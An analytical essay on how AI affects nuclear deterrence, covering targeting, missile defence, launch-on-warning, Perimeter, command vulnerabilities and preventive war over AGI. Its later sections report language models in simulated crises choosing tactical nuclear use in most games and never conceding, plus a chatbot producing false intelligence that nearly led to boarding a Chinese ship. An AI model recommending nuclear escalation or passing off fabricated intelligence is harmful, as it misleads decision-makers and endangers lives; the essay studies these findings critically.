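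The fighting then turned into a hunt for mobile weapons. Iranian crews tried to bring out hidden missiles and drones and fire them before American drones overhead could find and destroy them. Afterwards each side assessed whether it had hit its target or needed to try again. The two sides repeated this whole sequence, from detection to confirmation, for weeks, so quickly that one military analyst called it a "90-second war".

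The figure of 10,000 covers targets of every kind, so it doesn't show what share of Iran's launchers survived, or how many of the destroyed launchers the Americans would have missed without AI. In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, the head of the US Air Force, predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, track and target anything moving on the surface of the earth. After that period ended, American drones were still waiting for Iranian launchers to come out of hiding.

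The campaign is poor evidence about a strike on a hidden nuclear arsenal, mainly because a conventional missile that escaped the attack might kill dozens of people, whereas a nuclear one could destroy a city. If the attackers destroyed a tenth of the remaining launchers each day, only about 5 percent would be left after four weeks, which matches the 95 percent success rate in the example of the 110 targets. But the Iranians could fire throughout those four weeks.

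American drones could also circle over Iran, which they could not expect to do over Russia or China at the start of a war. Iranian crews often gave away their positions by firing, whereas an attacker must find nuclear launchers before their first launch. Iran also had no missile submarines hidden in the ocean. The campaign does show that AI can help an air force work through a long list of targets quickly, which is useful against launchers the attacker can already see.

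Companies are also selling AI that watches for signs of nuclear activity. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes Rhombus Power, a firm with a $200 million US Air Force contract, which reportedly tracks North Korean missile launches for a government client. One of its products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 percent) proved accurate. That rate means little without knowing how hard the predictions were, but it is far below what a disarming strike would need. The firm claims that its software helped to calm a crisis between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not preparation for nuclear use. If that is true, better surveillance can reassure states as well as threaten them.

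### An improvement too small to disarm

An AI system could make a crisis more dangerous even if it fell far short of enabling a disarming strike. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) quoted a warning in Geist and Lohn's report that even a modest improvement in combining data about enemy missiles might substantially undermine a state's sense of security. Geist and Lohn thought a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that already worked. The owner's rival would still have forces to fire, and would feel pressure to use them before losing them.

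John Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's centre for military AI, has called using AI to continuously monitor other states' nuclear forces especially destabilising. Press notes that even people who doubt that AI is useful for finding launchers accept that the officers responsible for hiding them will feel less confident. Fearon concedes that AI might reduce the damage an attacker should expect from retaliation, at least until the other side adapts.

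Before Belmor bought submarines, it had 100 missiles on lorries, 40 of which would have survived a surprise attack. If Arva's new software cut the number of surviving missiles to 25, Arva still could not disarm Belmor. Belmor's retaliation would exceed the 20 warheads that Arva finds unbearable, so Arva would have no more reason to strike first in peacetime than before.

In a crisis, Arva's leaders would compare the 25 warheads they would face if they struck first with the hundred that might arrive if Belmor did. If damage rises in proportion to the number of warheads, striking first looks better than waiting once they think an attack is more than 25 percent likely, down from 40 percent. Belmor's leaders can make the same calculation, but they have to guess how many of their missiles would survive. If they guess five when the true number is 25, they will think Arva would strike when it was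 only 5 percent sure of an attack.

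## Using AI to defend against retaliation

A state that destroys most of its rival's nuclear weapons on the ground still has to survive retaliation with the rest. Missile defence works best against a small number of missiles, so building it can look like preparation for a first strike.

### Twenty-two warheads or 440

Suppose Belmor now has 440 warheads and a first strike by Arva would destroy 95 percent of them. The remaining 22 are still more than the 20 that Arva finds unbearable. If Arva also has a defence that stops each incoming warhead with probability 0.8, independently of the others, an average of 4.4 of the 22 get through. The chance that none does is 0.8 to the 22nd power, or about 0.7 percent, so Arva should still expect to lose cities. But the defence has brought its expected losses far below its limit.

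If Belmor fires first, Arva faces all 440 warheads. Even with an interceptor for every warhead, about 88 would land. With only 100 interceptors, each aimed at a different warhead, Arva would stop about 80, and about 360 would land. If Arva strikes first, it faces only the 22 surviving warheads and could fire four of those 100 interceptors at each. If the interceptors' failures really were independent, Arva would have a 97 percent chance of stopping every warhead.

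The limited supply of interceptors rewards striking first. An unlimited supply would cut Arva's losses by four-fifths whoever fired first, so its losses from firing first would still be 5 percent of its losses from firing second, as they were without a defence. With 100 interceptors and one shot at each warhead, that ratio falls to 4.4 over 360, or about 1.2 percent.

Belmor can make the same calculation. Before Arva built the defence, Belmor needed 400 warheads to land an average of twenty after a first strike. Because Arva can now stop 80, Belmor needs 100 to survive the strike, which requires an arsenal of 2,000. Arva's hundred interceptors have given Belmor a reason to build 1,600 more warheads, even if Arva never intends to attack.

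### From launch to interception

The 80 percent in this example is generous. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) examines how well the United States could stop one North Korean intercontinental missile, or ten launched in quick succession. The existing American system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Each carries a "kill vehicle" that is designed to destroy a warhead in space by colliding with it.

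Detecting a launch is the easiest part of missile defense. A missile's engines burn for three to five minutes, and infrared satellites and radars pick up the launch within one minute. AI would improve this little, though it might help track gliding weapons that change course.

Once the engines stop, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, and the defenders have to tell it apart from everything travelling with it. In a near-vacuum, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The attacker can release balloons that resemble the warhead, or hide the warhead in a balloon so that it resembles the decoys. The kill vehicle first detects these objects about a minute before impact, as points of light.

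AI could help most with telling warheads from decoys. Software could compare how each object wobbles, cools and reflects radar, and combine readings from many sensors. But it would need examples to learn from, and the defenders are unlikely to have seen the enemy's best decoys. American tests are a poor substitute, because where they included decoys, the designers made them much brighter or dimmer than the target and programmed the difference into the interceptor. An attacker can also blind the sensors. A one-megaton nuclear explosion 400 kilometres up would create a cloud of ionised gas more than 400 kilometres wide. Many radars would struggle to track anything behind it, and better software could not recover signals that never reached them.

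Fire control means deciding which interceptor to send at which object, and when. AI could make those decisions faster than people can. Ideally, operators would save interceptors by shooting, checking the result and shooting again only at what was left. But the United States has never tested its system this way, and the system's sensors may not be able to distinguish a destroyed warhead from a destroyed piece of rocket. The alternative is to fire four or five interceptors at every suspicious object. That would use up all 44 American interceptors on about ten objects, so a single missile with a dozen good decoys could exhaust the supply.

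The interceptor then has to hit its target. American interceptors have done so in 11 of 20 tests since 1999, and the testers chose the conditions to favour success. At that rate, four independent shots would destroy a target 96 percent of the time, but the American Physical Society warns that extra shots add little if all the interceptors share a design flaw or home in on the same decoy. Each interceptor of the next model will cost more than half a billion dollars, including development.

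Hitting the missile while its engines are still burning would avoid the decoys, because it has not released them yet. The interceptor must be close by at launch, and for missiles launched from the interior of Russia or China, that means in orbit. Satellites low enough to reach a missile in time cannot stay above one place, so at any moment most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares cost estimates for Congress, estimated the cost of such a constellation in May 2026. According to extracts from the estimate in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, it would take 7,800 satellites to engage ten missiles launched at about the same time. Drag from the upper atmosphere would bring each satellite down within about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for two decades would take about 30,000 in total.

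AI could save seconds in deciding to fire, which would extend an interceptor's reach in a three-minute engagement, but it can't keep a satellite above a missile field. Cheaper rockets would not help much either, since launches make up less than 5 percent of the estimated cost. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026), an independent study, found that the number of satellites needed depends heavily on how long the target's engines burn, and that Russia and China could easily field effective countermeasures.

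### The treaty and Star Wars

The United States and the Soviet Union once agreed to leave themselves open to retaliation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 let each country defend two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and two years later they cut the limit to one site. The Soviets kept their site around Moscow, while the Americans put theirs beside a missile field in North Dakota and soon shut it down.

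In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles useless. His proposal became the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars. In the same speech he conceded that defences paired with offensive weapons could look like an aggressive policy. Within days the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, said the policy was aggressive. He pointed out that the United States was also improving its offensive missiles, and called the plan an attempt to disarm the Soviet Union by making it unable to retaliate.

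At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would confine the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile defence programme, to laboratories. Reagan refused, and they reached no deal. The following year Gorbachev agreed to a treaty on intermediate-range missiles without this condition. Soviet scientists had been advising that decoys and other countermeasures would cost far less than the defence. The programme never came close to its goals, but it helped block an agreement on deep cuts while it was still mostly research. The Soviet reaction shows that fear of a defence can fade when the other side has time to develop cheap countermeasures.

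The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, saying it needed protection from countries such as North Korea, Iran and Iraq. In 2016 Congress removed the word "limited" from its description of the attack that American defences should be able to stop.

### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered a much larger defence in January 2025, covering attacks by Russia and China as well. That May he said that the system, now renamed Golden Dome, would cost $175 billion and be ready within three years. He also said it would protect the country "close to 100%", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Defense panels still not clear on Golden Dome’s attributes*. The Pentagon has since raised the price to $185 billion. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (November 2026) reports that the Pentagon aims for a first working capability by the summer of 2028 and completion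 in 2035. The programme's deputy director said that its command-and-control system had passed several tests "with flying colors", but her office has released few details. Congress has provided nearly $25 billion so far, and senators disagree about how to pay for the rest.

The CBO estimated that a system matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, 60 percent of it for interceptors in space. The $185 billion and $1.2 trillion figures cover different periods and probably different systems, so the gap between them should not be treated as an overrun. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, says outside analysts are not estimating the cost of what he is building. David Mosher, who leads the CBO's work on national security, acknowledges that he doesn't know what Guetlein is building. Mosher said the programme office has refused to meet his staff, according to Federal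 News Network's *Golden Dome cost estimate draws Pentagon pushback* (2026).

Guetlein has told lawmakers that he will not put space-based interceptors into production if they prove unaffordable, according to MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years*. He would then have to rely more on hitting warheads in space, where they travel among decoys. He hopes that AI, lasers and better data processing will make each interception cheaper, but the Pentagon has published nothing that would let outsiders judge how much AI could contribute.

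Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* quotes the budget office's judgement that the trillion-dollar version could "fully engage" an attack from North Korea or a small one from Russia or China, but that a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack would overwhelm it. Engaging a missile means shooting at it, which may not destroy it. That limit would not reassure a government worried about a first strike, because after one it could no longer launch a full-scale attack. The American Physical Society notes that if the navy's newer interceptors join those in Alaska and California, the total number of interceptors will far exceed the number of Chinese missiles likely to survive an American first strike.

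### How Russia and China have responded

China and Russia make this argument themselves. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025) calls Golden Dome "deeply destabilizing". It accuses some nuclear powers of acquiring the means for a disarming strike while planning "to repel a radically weakened retaliatory strike with air and missile defense assets". It also objects that the United States no longer accepts the link between offensive and defensive weapons on which the ABM Treaty rested. In May 2026, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin again said that Golden Dome threatens strategic stability, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

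The two governments had diplomatic reasons to say this whether or not they believed it, and their statement did not mention that Russia and China have missile-defence programmes too. Their weapons are stronger evidence of what they believe, because weapons cost money. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered cruise missile, a gliding warhead and Poseidon, a drone that approaches a coast underwater, where no missile defence could stop it. In 2021 China reportedly tested a gliding weapon that first entered orbit, and it has been building hundreds of missile silos. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that China's arsenal is on course to grow from about 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035.

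Russia's new weapons make most sense as a response to missile defence, since its older missiles could already overwhelm the 44 American interceptors. China's build-up is harder to attribute to missile defence, because more silos also protect its missiles against more accurate American warheads, and Beijing may want a larger arsenal for a crisis over Taiwan. The build-up was also well under way before Trump announced Golden Dome.

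### What a limited defence is good for

Supporters of missile defence can accept that no shield would stop a full Russian attack. Peters (2026) argues in *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* that defences deter attacks and give leaders time and options in a crisis. A president who expects to stop one or two North Korean missiles has less reason to bomb their launch sites beforehand. The Pentagon's testing office says the existing system can defend against a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures. But the American Physical Society expects the system to perform poorly in a real attack, mainly because it doubts that the countermeasures would stay simple.

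A limited defence also makes an attacker's plans less certain. Suppose Belmor wants to destroy one Arvan base as a warning. Without a defence, one reliable missile is enough. If Arva stops 80 percent of warheads, Belmor has to fire eleven for a 90 percent chance that at least one gets through, and eleven missiles no longer look like a warning. Belmor might give up the idea, or it might decide that any attack should be on a large scale. The budget office raised the second possibility about Golden Dome.

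The effect of a defence also depends on what it protects. Interceptors around Arva's missile fields would help its missiles survive an attack, but Belmor could still retaliate against Arva's cities. This would make a first strike less attractive to Belmor without making one more attractive to Arva. Golden Dome is meant to cover the whole country, so it would protect both missiles and cities. A rival planning for the worst will think mostly about the protection of cities.

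Critics say that such defenses lead rivals to build more weapons and to consider using them earlier. For example, Belmor might adopt launch on warning, firing before Arva's missiles land. In the case of Arva and Belmor, the critics are plainly right about the incentive to build. Whether they are right about Golden Dome depends on how well Russian and Chinese planners think it will work. Those planners know that the Americans have missed nearly half their targets in easy tests, but they also have to plan their forces decades ahead.

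They may reasonably insure themselves against a defence that turns out better than its record.

### Bombs that arrive by other routes

Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, thinks a perfect defence is even less likely than a perfect first strike, however capable AI becomes. An attacker can send gliding or orbiting weapons on paths that change at random, add decoys and keep increasing the numbers until no computer can sort the data in time. Even if the defence stopped every missile, the attacker could release underwater drones near a port or smuggle small bombs into cities in advance. Fearon asks why a country that fails to keep out huge volumes of drugs should expect to keep out bombs.

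This is a strong reason for a leader to doubt that any shield would make an attack safe, but restoring deterrence this way would carry risks. A government that hides bombs in foreign cities has to trust the people guarding them, and if the other side finds one during a crisis, it will probably conclude that an attack has begun. Drones and smuggled bombs also take time to prepare, so a state that relies entirely on missiles would be exposed until it had them.

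### The years before a defence is finished

The American Physical Society points out that a defence against nuclear missiles affects the arms race immediately but gives decisive protection only once it is nearly perfect. If Golden Dome keeps to its schedule, the finished version will come seven years after the first working one. A rival that expects to lose its ability to retaliate has a reason to act during those years.

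A war could start with a non-nuclear attack on the defence itself. Interceptor satellites pass many times a day over the country whose missiles they are meant to stop, and shooting some of them down would kill nobody. That country's government might see this as a low-risk way to stop the defence from maturing, and the other side might see it as the opening move of a nuclear war.

A long schedule also gives rivals time to adapt. Building thousands of satellites is slow and easy to watch, and China could add warheads and decoys in the meantime. In the bargaining models, gradual shifts in power are much less likely to lead to war than sudden ones.

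Software could make the shift sudden. At a later stage of the race, Belmor might have enough warheads for 60 to survive a first strike, while Arva has plenty of interceptors but keeps hitting decoys. If Arva stops 30 percent of those 60 warheads, 42 land, and Belmor's deterrent holds. If a new AI system then distinguishes warheads from decoys well enough to raise the rate to 80 percent, only 12 land. Arva could install the system in an afternoon, and satellite photographs would not show the change. Arva's leaders would have trouble knowing whether it worked because they would never have tested it against Belmor's real decoys. Belmor's leaders would know even less, and they might have to decide in a crisis whether to assume it worked.

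## How fear of a disarming strike changes warning, command and launch plans

A government that doubts its nuclear forces would survive an attack can build more of them, but that takes years. In a crisis it can only change how it handles the weapons it already has. It can scatter them, keep them ready to fire, plan to launch before the enemy's warheads land, or let junior commanders or a machine decide whether to launch. These measures all make a disarming strike less attractive to the enemy, but they also make it easier to start a nuclear war by mistake.

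### Dispersal and alert

Dispersal is the mildest response. If Belmor dispersed its missile lorries, Arva would have to find each one again, but dispersal can look like preparation to launch, as in the border crisis. Moving weapons also makes accidents more likely. In the 1960s the United States kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that an attack on their airfields could not destroy them all. In January 1966 one of these bombers collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain, and the conventional explosives in two of its hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium. Two years later another bomber crashed in Greenland, and the United States ended the flights.

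Raising the alert level means putting crews at their posts and readying weapons to fire within minutes of an order. This deters an enemy who hopes to catch the force unprepared. It also leaves less time to notice an error, and it can frighten the other side into raising its own alert. China went on full alert in October 1969 because it feared a surprise attack, but no attack came.

### Launching before the warheads land

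A state that plans to *launch on warning* fires after its sensors report incoming missiles and before they land. This can restore deterrence without adding weapons. Only 22 of Belmor's 440 warheads would survive Arva's first strike, and Arva's hundred interceptors might well stop them all. If Belmor launched half its warheads in time, Arva would stop about 80 and the other 140 would land.

In exchange, Belmor accepts that a false alarm could start a war. Suppose one false alarm a year is convincing enough to reach Belmor's leaders, and they have a 99 percent chance of dismissing each one. Over twenty years, they would still have about an 18 percent chance of launching in response to a false alarm.

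Leaders would also have to decide quickly. According to AI Frontiers, they have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning and choose a response. Gliding weapons that steer around sensors could cut that to less than ten.

Leaders are more likely to believe an alarm if they already thought an attack was likely. A warning system might detect 99 percent of real attacks and give a false alarm on one day in a thousand. In calm times, leaders might put the chance of an attack on any given day at one in a million. An alarm would raise that to only about 0.1 percent, so they could assume a fault. In a crisis, they might put the daily chance at one in a hundred, and the same alarm would make them 91 percent sure of an attack. If they had exaggerated the danger and the true daily chance was one in 100,000, only about one such alarm in a hundred would be real.

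### RYAN and the false alarm of 1983

Soviet leaders feared a disarming strike in the early 1980s. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, launched an intelligence programme called RYAN, a Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack". Officers abroad had to watch for signs that the West was preparing one, such as lights burning late in government ministries. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them, and the reports increased the alarm in Moscow.

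The programme also used a computer model of the balance of power. According to a declassified 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the model combined about 40,000 weighted military, economic and political factors into a score for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. Soviet analysts considered 60 tolerable, but the score had fallen to 45 by 1984.

The model was supposed to warn Soviet leaders when the United States might feel strong enough to attack. But a score for relative power is weak evidence of whether an enemy intends to use that power, and the computer calculated its precise-looking number from weights based on people's judgements. The board thought the Soviet fear was genuine and that a NATO exercise in November 1983 had been dangerous, but some historians find little evidence that Soviet leaders expected an imminent attack.

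On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm. He doubted that the Americans would start a war with five missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off clouds.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Delegating Destruction* that if Petrov had reported an attack, Soviet leaders could have ordered immediate retaliation. The leaders might instead have waited for radar confirmation. Petrov kept thinking an attack was unlikely while his government was looking for signs of one, and another officer might not have.

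### Delegating the decision, and Perimeter

An attacker might try to prevent retaliation by killing the people who can order it. *Delegation* counters this by letting others decide whether to retaliate if the leaders are dead or out of reach. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. British prime ministers write letters instructing their submarine commanders what to do if Britain has been destroyed.

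A loyal officer with poor information may be as dangerous as a rogue one. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow. By some accounts, the captain thought war might have begun and wanted to fire the torpedo, but a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

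The Soviet Union later built a partly automated form of delegation called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. People often describe it as a machine that would launch missiles by itself, but in Schwartz and Horowitz's account a person made the final decision:

- Someone first had to switch the system on.
- It then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
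- If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership.
- If the link was dead, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

The Soviet Perimeter system may still be active in some form. It could have made a mistaken launch less likely, because a leader unsure about a warning could switch it on and wait, confident that others would retaliate if he died. But the Soviet government kept it secret, which limited its value as a deterrent. And if the system's sensors and communications failed together, an isolated officer might have believed that his country had been destroyed.

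Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a similar system, as Schwartz and Horowitz report. Supporters of automation argue that new weapons leave too little time for people to respond, so a machine would make retaliation more certain. Critics reply that the machine could fail or an enemy could hack it, and that people might trust it too much to correct it. Nobody could undo a nuclear launch, whereas the American stock market quickly recovered after automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off it in 2010.

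### Automated threats as leverage

A state might also automate its launch system to coerce an opponent in a crisis. A threat of nuclear war over a limited dispute is hard to believe when the other side can retaliate, because carrying it out would be suicidal. The prospect of retaliation would not stop a computer from launching. Schwartz and Horowitz used surveys about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030 to test whether automation makes such threats more convincing.

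In a September 2023 survey, 800 members of the British public read that Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In another, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. Respondents who read about the AI system were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed it was on.

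Respondents who read the automated version thought nuclear use was about 12 percentage points more likely if NATO crossed the line. They also put the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher. Twenty percent of them strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group. In both groups, between 42 and 47 percent still supported crossing it.

A second survey in February 2024, of about 1,060 people, removed the sentences saying whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Respondents again found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. In October 2024 the researchers surveyed 117 Members of Parliament, who each read both versions in random order. Their support for crossing the line was about nine points lower under the automated threat, even though they put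 the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in both cases and didn't think the automated threat made an accident more likely.

The automated threat seemed more credible to the public but not to the MPs, who were nonetheless more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates, or may have thought a machine would give them a better excuse for retreating. Everyone in the experiment was told that the system was on, which a real government would have great difficulty establishing. The experiment gives some reason to think automation might tempt a reckless leader, but it can't show how a cabinet would react in a real crisis.

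### Attacks on command systems

A missile that survives a first strike is useless if its crew never receives an order to fire. This hurdle on Wohlstetter's list is unusual because a single failure could keep the whole force from firing. If 60 of Belmor's warheads would survive a strike, but Arva had a 30 percent chance of blocking every launch order, Belmor could deliver 42 on average but would have a 30 percent chance of delivering none.

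Because militaries try to keep their command networks separate from the internet, an intruder would probably have to get in through a supplier, a maintenance computer or an insider. The intruder could then blind the warning sensors, make them report an imaginary attack or stop orders from arriving. AI could help attackers find software flaws faster, but also help defenders fix them first. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks (2026) that the Pentagon was working on AI for the cybersecurity of its nuclear command systems, though nuclear uses of AI were a low priority overall.

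Arva cannot show that it has broken into Belmor's network without helping Belmor fix the weakness, so Belmor has to guess how exposed it is. If Belmor finds an intruder during a crisis, it may be unable to tell whether Arva is only spying or is preparing to block launch orders. Even an ordinary fault could look like an attack. In October 2010, a hardware failure disrupted communications with 50 American missiles for most of an hour. A government that thinks its orders may soon stop getting through has a reason to send them early or delegate the decision to launch.

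James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that fear of a disarming strike could arise even if neither side meant to attack nuclear forces. *Entanglement* means that nuclear and conventional forces depend on the same satellites, radars and communications. American early-warning satellites, for instance, watch for nuclear missiles but can also help defend against conventional ones. In a conventional war, Russia or China might attack those satellites to get its conventional missiles through. The United States would then be less able to detect a nuclear attack, and might suspect that the attack on its satellites was the start of one. The United States said in its 2018 nuclear strategy that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a non-nuclear attack on its warning or command systems.

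No war has tested Acton's argument. A government that understands the danger might leave shared systems alone, which would make entanglement a deterrent. But it would have to know which of its enemy's systems are shared, and commanders losing a conventional war might attack them anyway. An AI tool that spread through a military network by itself could also reach a nuclear system that its operators meant to avoid.

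### A false report about a Chinese ship

AI can also mislead a government by giving it bad intelligence. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, described American plans to intercept the ship.

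Four of CNN's anonymous sources described the plans, two said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two said military aircraft were already in the air, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026). According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, an analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report.

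Officials found the error just before the operation and called it off. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement, and boarding a ship is still far from nuclear use. AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reported that the US command responsible for the Middle East did not immediately respond to questions. No official had publicly confirmed the story, and CNN could not find out what the cargo was.

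If the account is accurate, the report's standard format helped hide the claim's source. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”?*, warn of *automation bias*, the human tendency to trust and follow computer output. The officers planning to board the ship may not have known they were trusting a computer.

### Language models in simulated crises

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could also influence leaders by recommending what to do. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players chose at the same time from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

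At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. No player chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once, when Gemini did so in a scenario about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, because the simulation randomly made some actions more extreme than the player had chosen. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline but used them in every game with a deadline.

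The 95 percent figure is the share of games with at least one nuclear attack. AI Frontiers reports it as the models reaching for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", which is easy to misread as a share of choices. The average game had about 31 choices, so if each had an independent 10 percent chance of being a nuclear attack, about 96 percent of games would include at least one.

The rules also encouraged escalation, because the player who chose the more forceful action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and that newer models may behave differently. There were no human players for comparison. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all the games were in English, and some models recommend nuclear strikes far less often when they reason in Japanese.

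A much larger test gave less dramatic results. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models. On the escalation questions, each model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of its answers. Most of these were threats, and no model chose actual use in more than 1.9 percent of answers. But when the researchers asked each escalation question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the questions. This inconsistency would make the models poor advisers in a crisis, even if they are usually cautious.

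### How better analysis could help

Chris McGuire, a former arms-control official, told ChinaTalk that keeping AI out of nuclear command systems altogether would be a serious mistake. He expects AI to be very useful for early warning, as long as the president makes the decision to launch. If analysts now need six of the fifteen available minutes to check a warning, and software could do it in one, the president would have fourteen minutes to decide instead of nine.

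Better software could also prevent false alarms. A warning system that gives one false alarm every 1,000 days would produce about seven in twenty years. If AI cut the rate to one every 100,000 days, the chance of any false alarm in twenty years would be only about 7 percent. Frightened leaders would then have fewer chances to make a mistake.

It is hard to prove that the software would raise a false alarm on only one day in 100,000. That is one false alarm in about 274 years, far longer than anyone could test the system. Engineers could simulate attacks, but they have no data from a real nuclear war to check the simulations against. Sensors that share a weakness could also fail together. AI is therefore most likely to help if it gives officers extra evidence and more time, and if their government doesn't respond by demanding a faster launch.

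### What Biden and Xi said about human control

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in Biden's White House, told ChinaTalk that the two governments put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting, but that he would not call it an agreement. The statement included no way to check whether either side complied.

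The sentence was also narrower than the United States' 2022 promise to keep a human role in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz say that Russia has made no comparable pledge, but Jensen and colleagues count Russia among seven nuclear-armed states that have promised human control "in some form".

Launch on warning would be compatible with the sentence Biden and Xi endorsed, as long as a person gave the order. Perimeter would be too, since it left the final decision to an officer in a bunker. The sentence also doesn't cover how AI may shape the intelligence that leaders receive, and people were in charge throughout the reported incident with the Chinese ship.

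## Whether an AI lead would be large and lasting enough to provoke an attack

Launch on warning and delegated authority could start an unintended war. An AI race could also lead a state to attack deliberately because it expects a rival's AI to make that rival too strong to resist later. In the bargaining model, this happens only if the coming shift in power is large and sudden. Whether AI would cause such a shift depends on how far ahead the leader is, how soon others catch up, and how long it takes to turn better software into weapons.

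### What a government would weigh before attacking

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether the race for AGI could tempt states into preventive war. They left aside whether AGI is technically close and considered what would follow politically if rapid progress continued. Clark, in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, quotes the four variables in their framework:

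- what kind of shift in the balance of power the government expects;
- how well an attack, or another preventive measure, would work;
- what it would cost;
- whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable, which includes having to give in to excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

A discouraging answer to any one of these questions can prevent an attack. Belmor might expect a huge shift in Arva's favour, but if Arva keeps copies of its AI system in twenty places, bombing one of them achieves little. France might fall far behind the United States in AI and still not think of attacking, because it does not expect the two countries to fight.

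Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios in which these pressures might lead to war. According to the abstract of a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

The four variables may explain this difference. A state that is behind has to guess whether its rival will reach AGI, whether AGI will bring military dominance, and whether an attack would stop the rival. Even moderate doubts on each point leave only a small chance that an attack would avert a real danger. A state that already has AGI and has seen what it can do only has to guess whether an attack would work. It may also have better weapons for the attack and better defences against retaliation.

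The record of attacks on nuclear programmes fits this fairly well. Israel was the only nuclear-armed state in the Middle East when it bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and when it attacked Iran. States have also attacked when neither side had nuclear weapons. Allied commandos and bombers hit a heavy-water plant in Norway during the Second World War to keep Germany from building the first atomic bomb, and Iranian aircraft bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in September 1980, months before Israel did. But those attacks took place during existing wars, so the attackers were not risking a new one. The main counterevidence is that the United States let its own nuclear monopoly end in 1949.

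A monopolist might also have less need to attack. If AGI made Arva much richer and better armed every month, Arva could keep its advantage by advancing faster than Belmor. Arva would be most tempted to attack if it expected Belmor to catch up soon and to be dangerous when it did.

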